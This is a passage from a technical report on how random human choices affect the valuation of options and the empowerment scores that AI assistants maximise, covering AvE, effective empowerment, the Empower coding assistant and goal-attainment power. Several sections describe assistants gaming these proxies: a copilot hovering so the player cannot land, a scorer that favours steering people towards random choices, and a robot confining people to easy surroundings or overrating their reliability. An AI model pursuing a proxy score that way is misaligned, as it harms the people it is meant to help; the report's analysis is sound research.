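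None of the three views predicts deliberate switching. Boltzmann rationality allows people to vary their answers, but it treats the variation as error. The BPD allows a policy of mixing without giving a reason for it, and in an information-cost model the person gains nothing by mixing for its own sake. The commuter may similarly take A now and then because they like a change, in which case A is not an error. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that their data can't exclude a random-utility model in which tastes shift between questions, even when the person knows the questions are identical. Such a model would still have to explain why people paid for the coin. Hedging between lotteries also makes more obvious sense than hedging between two ways of doing a task at work.

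Choices that look random can also come from a fixed error. Suppose the commuter always overestimates how wet route B gets and takes A whenever it drizzles. The walks along A look random to an assistant that doesn't record the weather. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that much of the variability that researchers attribute to noise in the brain comes from faulty inference of this sort.

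Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) reach a different conclusion for decisions that combine several ambiguous cues. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, they attribute most of people's shortfall from ideal performance to imprecise calculation and less to bias. The review *Noise in Cognition* explains how an experiment can locate the noise. Participants see a series of striped patches, each a clue to the right answer, and the experimenter varies the number of patches. Noise in the final response enters once, however many patches there are, while noise in combining the clues builds up with each patch. In the experiment the review describes, noise in combining the clues could explain almost all the departures from ideal performance.

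This supports the first view's claim that errors are random, but they arise while people work out the answer, before they choose. A softmax rule applied to the true values wrongly places the errors at the moment of choice, and a β fitted to short problems will be too high for long ones. The review adds that a fixed but faulty calculation might also explain the results. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing separately whether people use the wrong strategy and whether they carry it out imprecisely, since both can be true at once. The repeated poor moves in Overcooked suggest that the balance differs between tasks, since people have much more chance to form habits when running around the same kitchen than when judging a row of patches.

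### Uneven odds and short time

An adaptive default should pull mistakes towards whatever is usually right. Dean and Neligh tested this with 54 people, who had to say whether a screen showed 47 or 53 red balls, for a prize of $10. When the two were equally likely, participants wrongly answered "47" on 29% of the screens with 53 red balls. When they knew that 47 had a probability of 85%, that error rate rose to 51%, while their mistakes on screens with 47 red balls fell from 23% to 9%.

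Softmax over the true payoffs can't explain this, because a correct answer was worth $10 in every case, but several other models can. A person with a fixed, blurry view of the screen would also lean towards the likelier answer if they took the odds into account. The BPD also predicts more mistakes in rare situations, up to the 50% expected from pure guessing, and the observed 51% is not clearly above that.

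The Shannon model predicts, more specifically, that as one answer becomes likelier, a person will either demand the same strength of evidence as before or stop looking and always give the likely answer. Those who kept looking came close to this prediction: the reliability of their answers changed significantly in only one of six comparisons. But of those the model predicted would stop, only about 30% gave the likely answer every time at each of the three uneven odds. People seem to keep checking for longer than is worthwhile under the model.

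The idea of a fixed capacity becomes relevant again when people face a time limit. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, had ten people move a handle towards one of four closely spaced, overlapping targets. After a target lit up, the person had to start moving within 300 milliseconds in one condition, and within a shorter time set for each person in the other. The movement itself always lasted 300 milliseconds, so the deadline mainly affected planning.

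With equally likely targets, people took 202 milliseconds on average to start moving under the longer deadline and 154 under the shorter one. Under the shorter deadline, their movements carried less information about the target (1.42 bits, down from 1.56), and they hit it less often. Nearly every theory predicts that haste makes people less accurate, so this hardly favours one view over another. A more useful result is that people achieved, on average, over 92% of the improvement in hits that the best possible strategy would have achieved with the same number of bits.

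Schach and colleagues then made one of the outer targets much more likely than the others. If people always processed the same number of bits, they should now have hit the target almost every time, because uneven targets take less information to tell apart. Instead, their hit rate stayed about the same and the information fell to between 1.0 and 1.1 bits. This rules out a capacity that stays fixed in bits when the targets' probabilities change. The results fit both a constant β and the assumption that people aim for a constant hit rate. The experiment had ten participants, so failing to reject a constant β is weak support for it. Schach and colleagues also point out that the same planning time may yield a different number of bits when the odds change, so the limit could still be time.

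That possibility matters when applying the laboratory results to an assistant. In the ball task people could count for as long as they liked, and in the reaching task they had a fifth of a second. A commuter who stops at a junction is somewhere in between, and may have a firm limit on some mornings and spare attention on others. Participants in both tasks also knew the prizes and the odds, and practised the same decision dozens or hundreds of times. An assistant usually has to infer the person's values from the same few choices it is trying to explain, which brings back the problem of scale. It could learn more by making information easier to get, for example by showing the day's conditions on each route before the commuter reaches the gates, and observing how the choices change. If the lapses along A then became rarer, at least some of the earlier ones would have come from the effort of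 finding out the conditions.

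## What an extra option is worth to the person choosing

Closing a gate is a bigger step than showing the commuter the day's conditions, because it removes a route. The record of past walks can't show whether that would help. Route C, for example, is worth 1, and the commuter takes it on about 1% of mornings at β = 1. This report's own calculations, below, apply four ways of valuing a menu to the same three routes. Three of the four are consistent with exactly the same choice probabilities.

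### Closing the worst route

Under Boltzmann rationality, the variation in the commuter's choices is error, so the menu is worth the average value of the walks they take. With all three routes open, that is 0.265 × 4 + 0.721 × 5 + 0.013 × 1, or 4.68. With C closed, the commuter takes A on 27% of mornings and B on 73%, and the average rises to 4.73. Closing any route worth less than the average raises the average. Closing A instead of C would raise it more, and closing both would raise it the most.

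If errors persist, closing C produces the same average gain, but the gain goes to fewer people. Suppose each commuter randomly forms a habit of always choosing the same option. About one in 76 then takes C every day. Closing C raises that person's expected value from 1 to 4.73, if they switch to A or B in the usual proportions, and doesn't change it for anyone else.

An information-cost model subtracts the effort of moving away from the default. With a uniform default over the open routes, the choices among A, B and C require 0.45 nats, so the menu is worth 4.68 − 0.45, or 4.23. Once C is closed, the default is an even split between A and B. The commuter's choices are only 0.11 nats away from that, and the menu is worth 4.62. The general formula is

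value of the menu = (1/β) × ln(the default-weighted average of exp(β × value)).

Ortega and Braun call this the certainty equivalent, the sure value a person would accept instead of facing the choice. It approaches the best option's value as β grows and the default's average value (3.33 here) as β falls to zero.

Most of the gain from closing C, 0.34 points out of 0.39, is saved effort, and the gain depends on the commuter's default changing when the gate closes. If the commuter would still head for the closed gate a third of the time by default, they have to process information to avoid it, and closing C lowers the value slightly, from 4.228 to 4.215.

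Random tastes give a different answer again. Perhaps the commuter occasionally wants to pass a bakery on route C. Each route's score is then how good it really is that morning, and the commuter, who knows the scores, always takes the best. If the errors in the Gumbel derivation are such changes in taste, and average zero, the menu is worth the expected highest score:

(1/β) × ln(the sum of exp(β × value)).

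This log-sum falls from 5.327 to 5.313 when C closes. It exceeds 5 because the commuter takes A or C only on mornings when that route beats B. They want C on 1.3% of mornings, and lose about one point on each of those if C is closed. Adding an entropy bonus to the average value gives the same figures. With C open, for example, 4.68 plus 0.645 nats is 5.327.

With a freely adapted default and known values, the commuter always takes B, so the menu is worth 5 with or without C.

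| How the menu is valued | All open | C closed | A closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average value, with random error | 4.68 | 4.73 | 4.93 |
| Information cost, uniform default over open routes | 4.23 | 4.62 | 4.33 |
| Entropy bonus, or random tastes known to the chooser | 5.327 | 5.313 | 5.018 |
| Information cost, adapted default and known values | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rows count different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

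### Pitis's case for the entropy bonus

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents often add an entropy bonus because it makes the agents explore. The bonus conflicts with expected utility theory if a softmax chooser's own behaviour counts as a lottery. The theory values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, so the three routes would be worth 4.68 and the extra 0.645 would be unjustified. Pitis removes the conflict by distinguishing the agent's choices from chance events.

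Pitis keeps the averaging rule for chance, which covers whatever the environment imposes, such as a flooded bridge. When the agent itself selects, he argues that its options can be worth more than any fixed lottery over the same outcomes. Suppose one commuter chooses among routes A, B and C at the usual frequencies, while a machine assigns another commuter the same routes at the same frequencies. Their walks are equally good on average, but the first commuter can still change course if something new turns up. Pitis calls the difference an option premium, the value of being able to choose an action instead of having it imposed.

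To find the size of the premium, he places two kinds of requirement on choices. The first is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which he applies to both the agent's behaviour and the value of a menu. For behaviour, it gives softmax, as in the earlier derivation from Luce's axiom. For the value of a menu, it means that the probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. The second is monotonicity, which means that better actions must be more likely to be chosen and that improving an action must never make the menu worse.

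The theorem applies to agents that have at least three actions and whose preferences over uncertain outcomes follow expected utility theory and are consistent over time. Such an agent meets the requirements if and only if, for some positive β, it chooses by softmax and values each menu by the log-sum. The premium then equals the entropy of its choices divided by β. Over many steps, this gives the "soft Bellman equation", in which the value of each situation is the log-sum of the values of the actions available there, including what those actions lead to.

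The proof depends on the value lost by removing an action that the agent chooses with probability p. Pitis shows that this loss must be −(1/β) × ln(1 − p), because a menu must have the same value whatever order its options are added in. For the commuter, route B alone is worth 5. Adding A, which the commuter then takes 27% of the time, raises the value by 0.313, and adding C, which the commuter takes 1.3% of the time, raises it by another 0.013. If C is added first, the commuter takes it 1.8% of the time and it contributes 0.018, and A then contributes 0.308. The total is 5.327 in either order.

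Plain averaging breaks the requirement on menu values. If several routes are equally good, closing one never changes the average, but the probability of taking it is a half on a menu of two and a third on a menu of three. Averaging also breaks monotonicity. If roadworks ended and route C improved from 1 to 2, the error-prone commuter's average would fall from 4.68 to 4.64, because they would take C more often. The logarithm of the mean, which is the menu's value when the default is uniform, also fails the requirement on menu values, even though the softmax choices are the same.

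So the theorem gives no independent reason to prefer the log-sum to the other rows of the table, because it rules them out through the requirement on menu values. Pitis describes that axiom as a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. He also offers a replacement, equivalent given the other assumptions, which requires that when an option improves slightly, the menu's value rises by that improvement times the probability of choosing the option. This is natural for someone who always picks what is best that morning, but not for someone who takes C by mistake.

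Pitis also concedes that he assumes choice is valuable and that the axioms don't explain why. The theorem doesn't determine β or the reward scale either. Anyone who doubts that an agent should value its own ability to choose can use the ordinary Bellman equation, which values a menu at its best option. He leaves the decision to the designer.

He proposes the axioms for designing agents, whereas Luce wanted to describe people. Applying the bonus to people can give odd results. At β = 0.5 the commuter's average falls to 4.34, but the log-sum rises to 6.11. The rise makes sense if a low β means that tastes vary a lot from morning to morning, because having a choice is then worth more. If a low β means carelessness, the formula gives the same menu a higher value because the commuter makes more mistakes.

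### Keeping options open for later

A more familiar reason for wanting options is that people may not know today what they will want tomorrow. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus from which a person later picks one item. Someone who knows their tastes and always picks the best item values a menu only for that item, so combining two menus is never strictly better than having the better one. Kreps still assumed that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, but allowed the combined menu to be strictly better than both. He showed that such preferences, if suitably consistent, fit a person who is unsure of their future tastes and expects to choose the best item once they know them.

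For example, the street market makes C the best route on one morning in twenty. On average, B alone is worth 5 and C alone 1.3, but a commuter who can take either route, and learns without effort whether the market is on before choosing, gets 5.1. Kreps's argument therefore gives C a value without using entropy or softmax, even if the commuter never makes a mistake.

The argument holds only if the person finds out what they want before choosing and then acts on it. C adds nothing for the inattentive commuter at β = 1, who never found it worth checking whether the market was on. A defender of flexibility could reply that the information may become easier to get, for instance if somebody puts up a sign, and that closing the gate would then have removed a useful option.

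People also sometimes want fewer options. A commuter who is trying to save money may prefer a route without the bakery, even though they would certainly stop there if they passed it. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) extended Kreps's analysis to allow a preference for commitment in some contingencies. Closing C could then help the commuter for a reason other than random error or the effort of choosing.

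### A scale from liking options to disliking them

Two rows of the table, the log-sum and the uniform default, turn out to be points on one scale. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, consider people who choose by softmax at every step and who correctly foresee how they will choose later. At β = 1, they value a menu at

ln(the sum of exp(value)) − κ × ln(the number of options),

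where κ measures choice aversion. At κ = 0 this is the log-sum, and the person welcomes every addition. At κ = 1 it is the value under a uniform default, and the person wants to add an option only if they would choose it more often than an even split implies.

The penalty is the same whichever item the person picks from a given menu, so κ doesn't affect the choice from that menu. Two commuters with κ = 0 and κ = 1 would always walk A, B and C at the same frequencies. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (2016), by Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, has a related result about repeated decisions with costly information. Its model, which has an optimally adapted default, fits choice data as well as a dynamic softmax model but makes different predictions about what would happen if circumstances changed.

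Fudenberg and Strzalecki's formula also implies that a little choice aversion is enough to reject C. With the usual values, a person is better off without C if κ is above about 0.03, while route A is worth keeping up to a κ of about 0.76. Values of κ between these figures match the common intuition that a decent second choice is worth having and a bad third one is a nuisance. Fudenberg and Strzalecki say that they themselves would sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to the same menu with several awful ones added, because choosing takes effort and they make mistakes.

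To measure κ, an observer has to watch people choose between menus. In one of Fudenberg and Strzalecki's examples, a magazine subscriber receives every issue, while a non-subscriber has to decide each time whether to buy. By their formula, someone who would skip a quarter of the issues, price aside, is more likely than not to subscribe if κ is above 0.42. The observer can also look at when people prefer to decide, because in this model people who like choosing prefer to decide early and people with a κ of 1 or more prefer to put decisions off. In 2015 Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how common these combinations of preferences were.

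Nordqvist (2026), in *An extra option can make an attractive menu less appealing, experiments find*, reports on 15 consumer studies by Stephanie Smith and Stephen Spiller of decisions made in stages, such as picking a restaurant and then a meal. Adding a less-preferred item to an otherwise attractive menu reduced the share of people who chose that menu. This result is hard to reconcile with the log-sum as a description of how those people valued menus, because the log-sum never falls when a menu grows. But the participants may have judged a menu by its general quality, and they might have ordered the same meal with or without the extra item.

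### Evidence on choice overload

If larger menus harm people, the harm should also show in what they do when they face one. The best-known evidence is a supermarket experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), described in the review *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*. A tasting booth with 24 jams attracted 60% of passers-by, and one with 6 jams attracted 40%. Of the people who stopped at the large display, 3% bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. That is about 2 buyers per hundred passers-by with 24 jams and 12 with 6.

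Later experiments did not consistently reproduce the result. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero, with a great deal of variation. To explain the variation, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people and identified four factors: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and their goal in looking at the options. *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (McShane and Böckenholt, 2017) found that the effect also depends substantially on which of six outcomes a study measures.

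The most recent of these meta-analyses is broader, and its results somewhat favour larger menus. Sethuraman, Gázquez-Abad and Martínez-López (2022), in *The effect of retail assortment size on perceptions, choice, and sales*, drew on 177 studies from 1970 to 2021. They counted benefits such as satisfaction and sales as positive, and harms such as overload and avoidance as negative. On average, a 10% larger assortment brought a net benefit about 0.8% larger, although this also varied with study design and setting.

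Survey results are similar. Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* reports that people in six countries described having too little choice much more often than too much, and that too little also seemed to do more harm. Participants reported too much choice only 6% of the time in Russia and 5% in India. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* describes an experiment with mental health exercises. People who could pick from 4 or 16 exercises appeared more likely to do one than people offered a single exercise, and were more satisfied with their decision.

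A believer in overload can answer that the usual test misses most of it. Experimenters typically check whether people choose a default, such as buying nothing, more often from a larger menu. But *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) points out that a larger menu should make the default less popular, because it contains more things to like. Suppose 12% of people buy from a table of 6 jams. If each further set of 6 were equally tempting and people's reactions to the sets were independent, 40% would buy from a table of 24. Overload could cut that to 13%, and the usual test would still miss it. The paper proposes comparing people's choices with the predictions of a model such as random utility. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the study behind this method did find that people chose the default more often from larger menus. The options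 in that study were arithmetic tasks and the default was a plain number, so working out the alternatives took effort.

We would expect overload under those conditions if the difficulty lies in evaluating options. Under the uniform-default formula, the number of options has no effect by itself. A menu with two copies of each route is still worth 4.23, and only a worse mix lowers the value. The log-sum has the opposite problem, because adding options raises it even when they are duplicates. Listing the two pavements of route B as separate routes raises it from 5.327 to 5.870, although the commuter has gained nothing. Pitis accepts that his axioms are unsuitable for near-duplicates like these.

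Choosing among three familiar routes every day is very different from choosing among 24 unfamiliar jams. Overload is therefore a weak reason to close C, and the main reason to close it would have to be walks that the commuter would regret. If the commuter were asked which gates they want open, they would be choosing between menus of routes, which would provide evidence that past walks can't. But their answer would reflect how they expect to use the routes. Someone who doesn't notice their own mistakes would ask to keep C open even if they only ever took it by accident.

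## How empowerment-seeking assistants treat human randomness

An assistant that seeks to empower people can choose which gates to open without asking the commuter. It scores each arrangement of the gates and prefers those with high scores. Researchers have proposed several such scores. If the commuter's choices become more random, one score stays the same, another can rise and a third falls.

### The spread of outcomes under random actions

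Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant has:

assistant's reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment.

The ordinary reward covers goals such as avoiding collisions, and c weights the second term. In their grid world, they estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. For tasks with continuous movement, they used a faster proxy, the variance of the end states from a few simulated random sequences.

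As with channel capacity, the random moves are used only to score the situation, so the assistant only needs to know which moves are possible. The person's skill hardly affects the score. With three gates open, the commuter's score is 1.58 bits whether they always take B or choose by rolling a die, and closing C lowers it to 1 bit in both cases.

The answer changes if a lapse counts as part of the world. Suppose the commuter decides on a route but sometimes misses the turning. The lapse doesn't affect capacity if the "action" is the street they end up on, but if the action is the decision, the lapse is noise in the channel and lowers capacity, just as the faulty wiring lowered the capacity of the two-lamp panel from 1 bit to 0.53. The variance proxy handles such noise badly, because the variance would still be high if the lamps flickered at random and the buttons did nothing. Du and colleagues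 acknowledge that the proxy assumes the noise is small and the same everywhere.

Their 2020 user study was, to their knowledge, the first to test the idea behind empowerment with real people. Participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but couldn't see where the flags were. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, only one of which had the empowerment term in its reward. They landed successfully 33% of the time with that copilot and 17% with the other.

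The empowerment copilot mostly slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer, although players said they had less control over sideways movement. When c was too high, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, so its empowerment score stays high even though the player never gets to use those options.

Before the study, Du and colleagues tested the copilots on simulated pilots, two of which made errors like those the first two views describe. One took a wrong action 30% of the time. It landed on 12% of attempts without a copilot, 9% with the ordinary copilot and 31% with the empowerment copilot. The other repeated its previous action 85% of the time, and its landing rates were 12%, 38% and 37%. So the empowerment term helped with independent errors and made almost no difference to persistent ones, though one pilot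 of each kind is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Information in the choices people actually make

Effective empowerment replaces the simulated random moves with the person's own behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines it as

effective empowerment = the expected sum, over time steps t, of γᵗ × I(aₜ ; s⁺ given sₜ).

Here I is mutual information, aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the state at that step, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later actions and sets how far ahead s⁺ tends to be.

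To estimate this, the researchers train one network to predict later states from the current state and both players' actions, and a second to predict them without the person's action. The assistant earns a reward when the first network gives a higher probability than the second to the state that actually follows. This method, called ESR, needs a record of the person's actions but no model of their goals or rationality.

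When the world is deterministic, each action has its own outcome, and the assistant looks one step ahead, the score equals the entropy of the person's actions, a measure of their randomness. Mutual information is the entropy of the action minus the uncertainty about the action that remains once the outcome is known. Here the outcome identifies the action, so no uncertainty remains. This observation and the calculations for it are this report's own.

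If the panel has eight buttons and eight lamps, someone who presses buttons uniformly at random scores the maximum, log₂ 8 or 3 bits, while someone who wants the fifth lamp every evening and always gets it scores zero. The commuter, who prefers B every morning, also appears more empowered the more randomly they choose, scoring 0.28 bits at β = 3, 0.93 bits at β = 1 and 1.58 bits at β = 0.

If the goal changes, the score may not depend on how randomly the person chooses. When the person is equally likely to want each lamp, a perfect chooser presses every button equally often over many evenings and scores 3 bits, the same as the random presser.

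An assistant can influence which choices people face, even though it can't make them choose at random. Suppose it can lead the commuter either to the familiar junction, where at β = 3 they nearly always take B, or to an unfamiliar one with eight lanes, where they would pick a lane at random. The score is 0.28 bits at the first and 3 bits at the second, so an assistant that looked one step ahead would lead them to the second.

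Effective empowerment depends on actual behaviour, so an option that the person never uses adds nothing to the score. Yang and colleagues, who use effective empowerment to measure harm to bystanders, illustrate it with two agents in locked rooms and say that the one with a key scores higher even if it never leaves. That is true of channel capacity, but under the formula for effective empowerment, an unused key has no effect on the score.

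### The link to reward

The researchers who introduced effective empowerment also give a theorem that connects it to reward for a Boltzmann-rational person:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × the person's average reward,

where e is about 2.72 and the average, over the rewards the person might have, lies between 0 and 1. So a high score implies at least some reward. If the score is 0.01 nats, the average reward is at least 0.27 at β = 1 and at least 0.027 at β = 10. The same score guarantees less for a more reliable person, and the theorem doesn't imply that raising the score always raises the reward.

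The theorem assumes that the possible rewards are spread uniformly, so that no state is more likely than another to be what the person wants, and that the person can eventually reach every state. It also requires γ to be close enough to 1, which means the assistant looks very far ahead.

The random presser can score 3 bits even though the theorem allows only a score close to 0 when β is close to 0, because the theorem applies to a long horizon. The effect of any single action eventually fades, after which the action is informative about later states only through what it reveals about the person's goal. A random press reveals nothing about the goal. As the horizon grows, the score therefore depends less on the channel between action and world and more on the channel between goal and action. If each lamp stays on only until the next press, the random presser's total score is 3 bits at γ = 0,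 0.43 bits at γ = 0.9 and 0.05 bits at γ = 0.99.

The experiments used γ = 0.9, which leaves some of the score for randomness. The argument also fails for choices that people can't undo. If the first press set the lamp permanently, its effect would never fade, and the random presser would score 3 bits at every horizon. This gap is serious because slips do the most harm when choices are irreversible.

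The results in the cooking game Overcooked were nevertheless good. There, the assistant played with a simulated partner trained to imitate recordings of people. The figures are average rewards.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

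AvE, the method of Du and colleagues, did far worse than a random assistant in two of the three kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a different pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the partner's action, but finishing the other soup might have earned a reward sooner.

These results are compatible with the observation about randomness, because the partner's policy was fixed and came from people who were trying to cook. An assistant could therefore raise the score mainly by making sensible actions more effective. Ellis and colleagues also cite a finding that effective empowerment correlates strongly with task performance among language-model agents. Testing for the problem would require partners who act purposefully in some places and erratically in others, so that the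 assistant could choose between those places. The Overcooked runs also included no real people.

### Stopping where the text becomes unpredictable

Ellis and colleagues built their coding assistant, Empower, on a simplified form of effective empowerment that considers only the next thing the programmer writes. The information this text carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the text's entropy. So if a language model can easily predict the text, the programmer gains little influence by writing it, and the assistant can write it instead.

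Ellis and colleagues cut an existing program at a random point and find the longest continuation that a language model gives a probability above a threshold. They then train the assistant to write only that continuation and stop. For example, the assistant might complete a standard loop that reads the input, then hand over when the programmer has to decide how to process it. The method needs no ratings from users. The training programs were another language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems.

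The 18 participants in the user study each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant came first. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (pieces of words) per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Comparison | p-value |
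| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| Found suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% | 0.24 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.012 |

Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may therefore have liked it because it interrupted them less, rather than because it stopped at the right places. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

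The simulations come closer to doing so, because they include assistants that stop after a fixed number of tokens. A language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems and could accept or reject each suggestion before adding a few tokens of its own. The simulated programmer solved more problems with Empower as the assistant than with any alternative. With one of the three assistant models, its success rate was more than double that with the strongest alternative. Averaged over the models, the improvement over a conventionally trained assistant was 192%. So where an assistant stops seems to matter, at least for a simulated programmer.

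Empower's rule treats unpredictable text as a decision that belongs to the programmer, but text may also be unpredictable because programmers make mistakes. If most programmers would write the correct text at that point, the model assigns it a high probability and the assistant supplies it, which may prevent a mistake. But if the correct text is hard to predict, as when a loop could end at either of two values, the assistant leaves the text to the programmer just where a person is likely to get it wrong.

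The entropy bound also fails to separate corrected mistakes from uncorrected ones, as effective empowerment would. If a programmer mistypes a name and corrects it a moment later, the slip has high entropy but no influence on the finished program. An uncorrected bug does influence the program, and both measures count it towards the programmer's empowerment.

Persistent errors create the opposite problem, because they are predictable. Suppose the assistant at the gates led the commuter along any route it predicted with a probability of at least about 80%, the threshold used in the simulations. After four walks along A, the BPD with α = 0.2 predicts A with 92% probability, so the assistant would take the commuter down A without asking, even if B is better and A is only a habit. Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would still predict B, with 72% probability, and the assistant would leave the choice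 to the commuter. A more accurate model of the person's habits would therefore make this assistant more likely to carry out their mistakes.

### Counting the goals a person would reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead of information. A goal is a set of states that the person might want to bring about. In the August 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham define the attainment of a goal as 1 once the person has reached it and 0 if the process ends without it. Before that,

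attainment now = γ × the expected attainment at the next step,

where the expectation uses a model of how the person acts when pursuing that goal. Apart from the discount γ, attainment is simply the probability that the person gets what they are after. Individual power, or goal-attainment power, is then

power = log₂ (the sum, over all possible goals, of attainment to the power ζ).

The exponent ζ, the reliability preference, has to be greater than 1. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, of power at any ζ. Someone with four possible goals who reaches whichever one they pursue half the time would also have 1 bit at ζ = 1, because four halves add up to 2. At ζ = 2 each goal contributes only a quarter, so this person's power is log₂ 1, or zero.

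Heitzig and Potham derive ζ > 1 from the requirement that power rise when attainment shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. They suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. With k outcomes to choose from, full control gives +log₂ k bits, and an outcome left entirely to chance gives −log₂ k. These one-step examples leave out the goal of being in the present state. The 2026 version normally includes that goal, which keeps power from falling below zero.

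For a perfectly rational person making a single choice, with ζ = 1 and each outcome as a separate goal, goal-attainment power is at least as large as channel capacity. This no longer holds once the person makes errors, because errors reduce goal-attainment power but do not change capacity.

The 2025 version models the person with a mixture of habit and softmax. Someone using the eight-lamp panel might press the first button out of habit on half of all evenings and otherwise never err. They would always get the first lamp when they wanted it and would get each of the others half the time, giving them 1.46 bits of power at ζ = 2. If they pressed a random button on those evenings instead, they would have 1.34 bits. Both kinds of error reduce power well below the full 3 bits, but the habit reduces it slightly less because it makes one goal certain.

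The person in this model also doesn't know what the robot intends and expects the worst action it hasn't ruled out. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot announces which button leads to which task, a rational person always gets what they want and has 1 bit of goal-attainment power. If it simply does A, the person has no choice and zero bits. If it secretly links the buttons to the tasks, the person has to guess, gets the right task half the time and has −1 bit at ζ = 2. Effective empowerment one step ahead would still be 1 bit here, because the person's guess fully determines what the robot does. Maximizing effective empowerment therefore gives the robot no reason to label the buttons, whereas maximizing goal-attainment power does.

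Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot that maximises goal-attainment power also has a reason to move people into situations where their β is higher. Suppose a person has β = 1 in a noisy room and β = 3 in a quiet one. If the right lamp has value 1 and the others 0, they get the right lamp 28% of the time in the noisy room and 74% in the quiet one. Moving to the quiet room raises their power from −0.68 to 2.14 bits.

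Reducing the noise in people's choices would really help them, as would teaching them or giving them clearer information. But a robot could also raise β by keeping people in easy, familiar surroundings, as long as these offered enough goals. It could also misjudge β. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce a convenient but inaccurate picture of human behaviour, and "wishful thinking" with it. A robot that thought people were more reliable than they are would overestimate the power it had given them.

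In a test of the 2025 version, a locked door in a small grid world separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one, and ζ was set to 2. In all five training runs, which differed only in their random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This shows that the robot can learn a useful sequence of steps from the power measure alone. The experiment gives little evidence about randomness, because it didn't vary how reliable the person was, and channel capacity would also favour opening the door. The August 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves scalable estimates and empirical tests to a companion paper. In its worked examples, the person's β affects how many options the robot offers, and their error rate affects how often it asks for confirmation.

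### Opposite signs for the same behaviour

The table applies the measures to one person at the eight-lamp panel, looking one step ahead. The right lamp is worth 1 and the others 0, and all scores are in bits. The calculations are again this report's own.

| β | Gets the right lamp | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment, same goal every evening | Effective empowerment, all goals equally likely | Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) |
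| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5% | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 1 | 28% | 3 | 2.88 | 3 | −0.68 |
| 3 | 74% | 3 | 1.55 | 3 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 95% | 3 | 0.39 | 3 | 2.87 |
| No limit | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The exact version of AvE corresponds to the capacity column. Empower's entropy bound gives the same values as effective empowerment here, because each press has its own outcome. At β = 0, a person has no say in which lamp they get, yet they have the highest possible score on the first two measures and the lowest on the last.

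A defender of the information measures could reply that they are meant for people with unknown goals, and that what looks random from outside may be a change of mind. Goal-attainment power can accommodate this if the model attributes the variation to the person's goals. Someone who wants a different lamp each evening and always gets it has 3 bits. If the commuter takes A because they feel like a change, their power stays the same if the model records a new goal, but falls if it records a failure to take B. The 2026 version accepts any model of how people act on their goals, so a designer could replace the softmax with the BPD or an information-cost model. People's power would still depend only on how often they reach their goals, not on how much effort it takes.

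## Which options the assistant keeps or removes

An assistant that maximises goal-attainment power must decide how many options to offer. Each extra option lets the person reach one more goal but also adds one more they could pick by mistake. Heitzig and Potham work out the best number of options for someone who chooses by softmax. That number changes a great deal if the same mistakes come from habit or limited attention.

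### The best length for a menu

Take the panel of buttons and lamps again, but let the assistant decide how many buttons, k, to install. With the right lamp worth 1 and the others 0, as before, the right button has a softmax weight of e^β and each wrong one has a weight of 1. The person therefore succeeds with probability

p = e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1).

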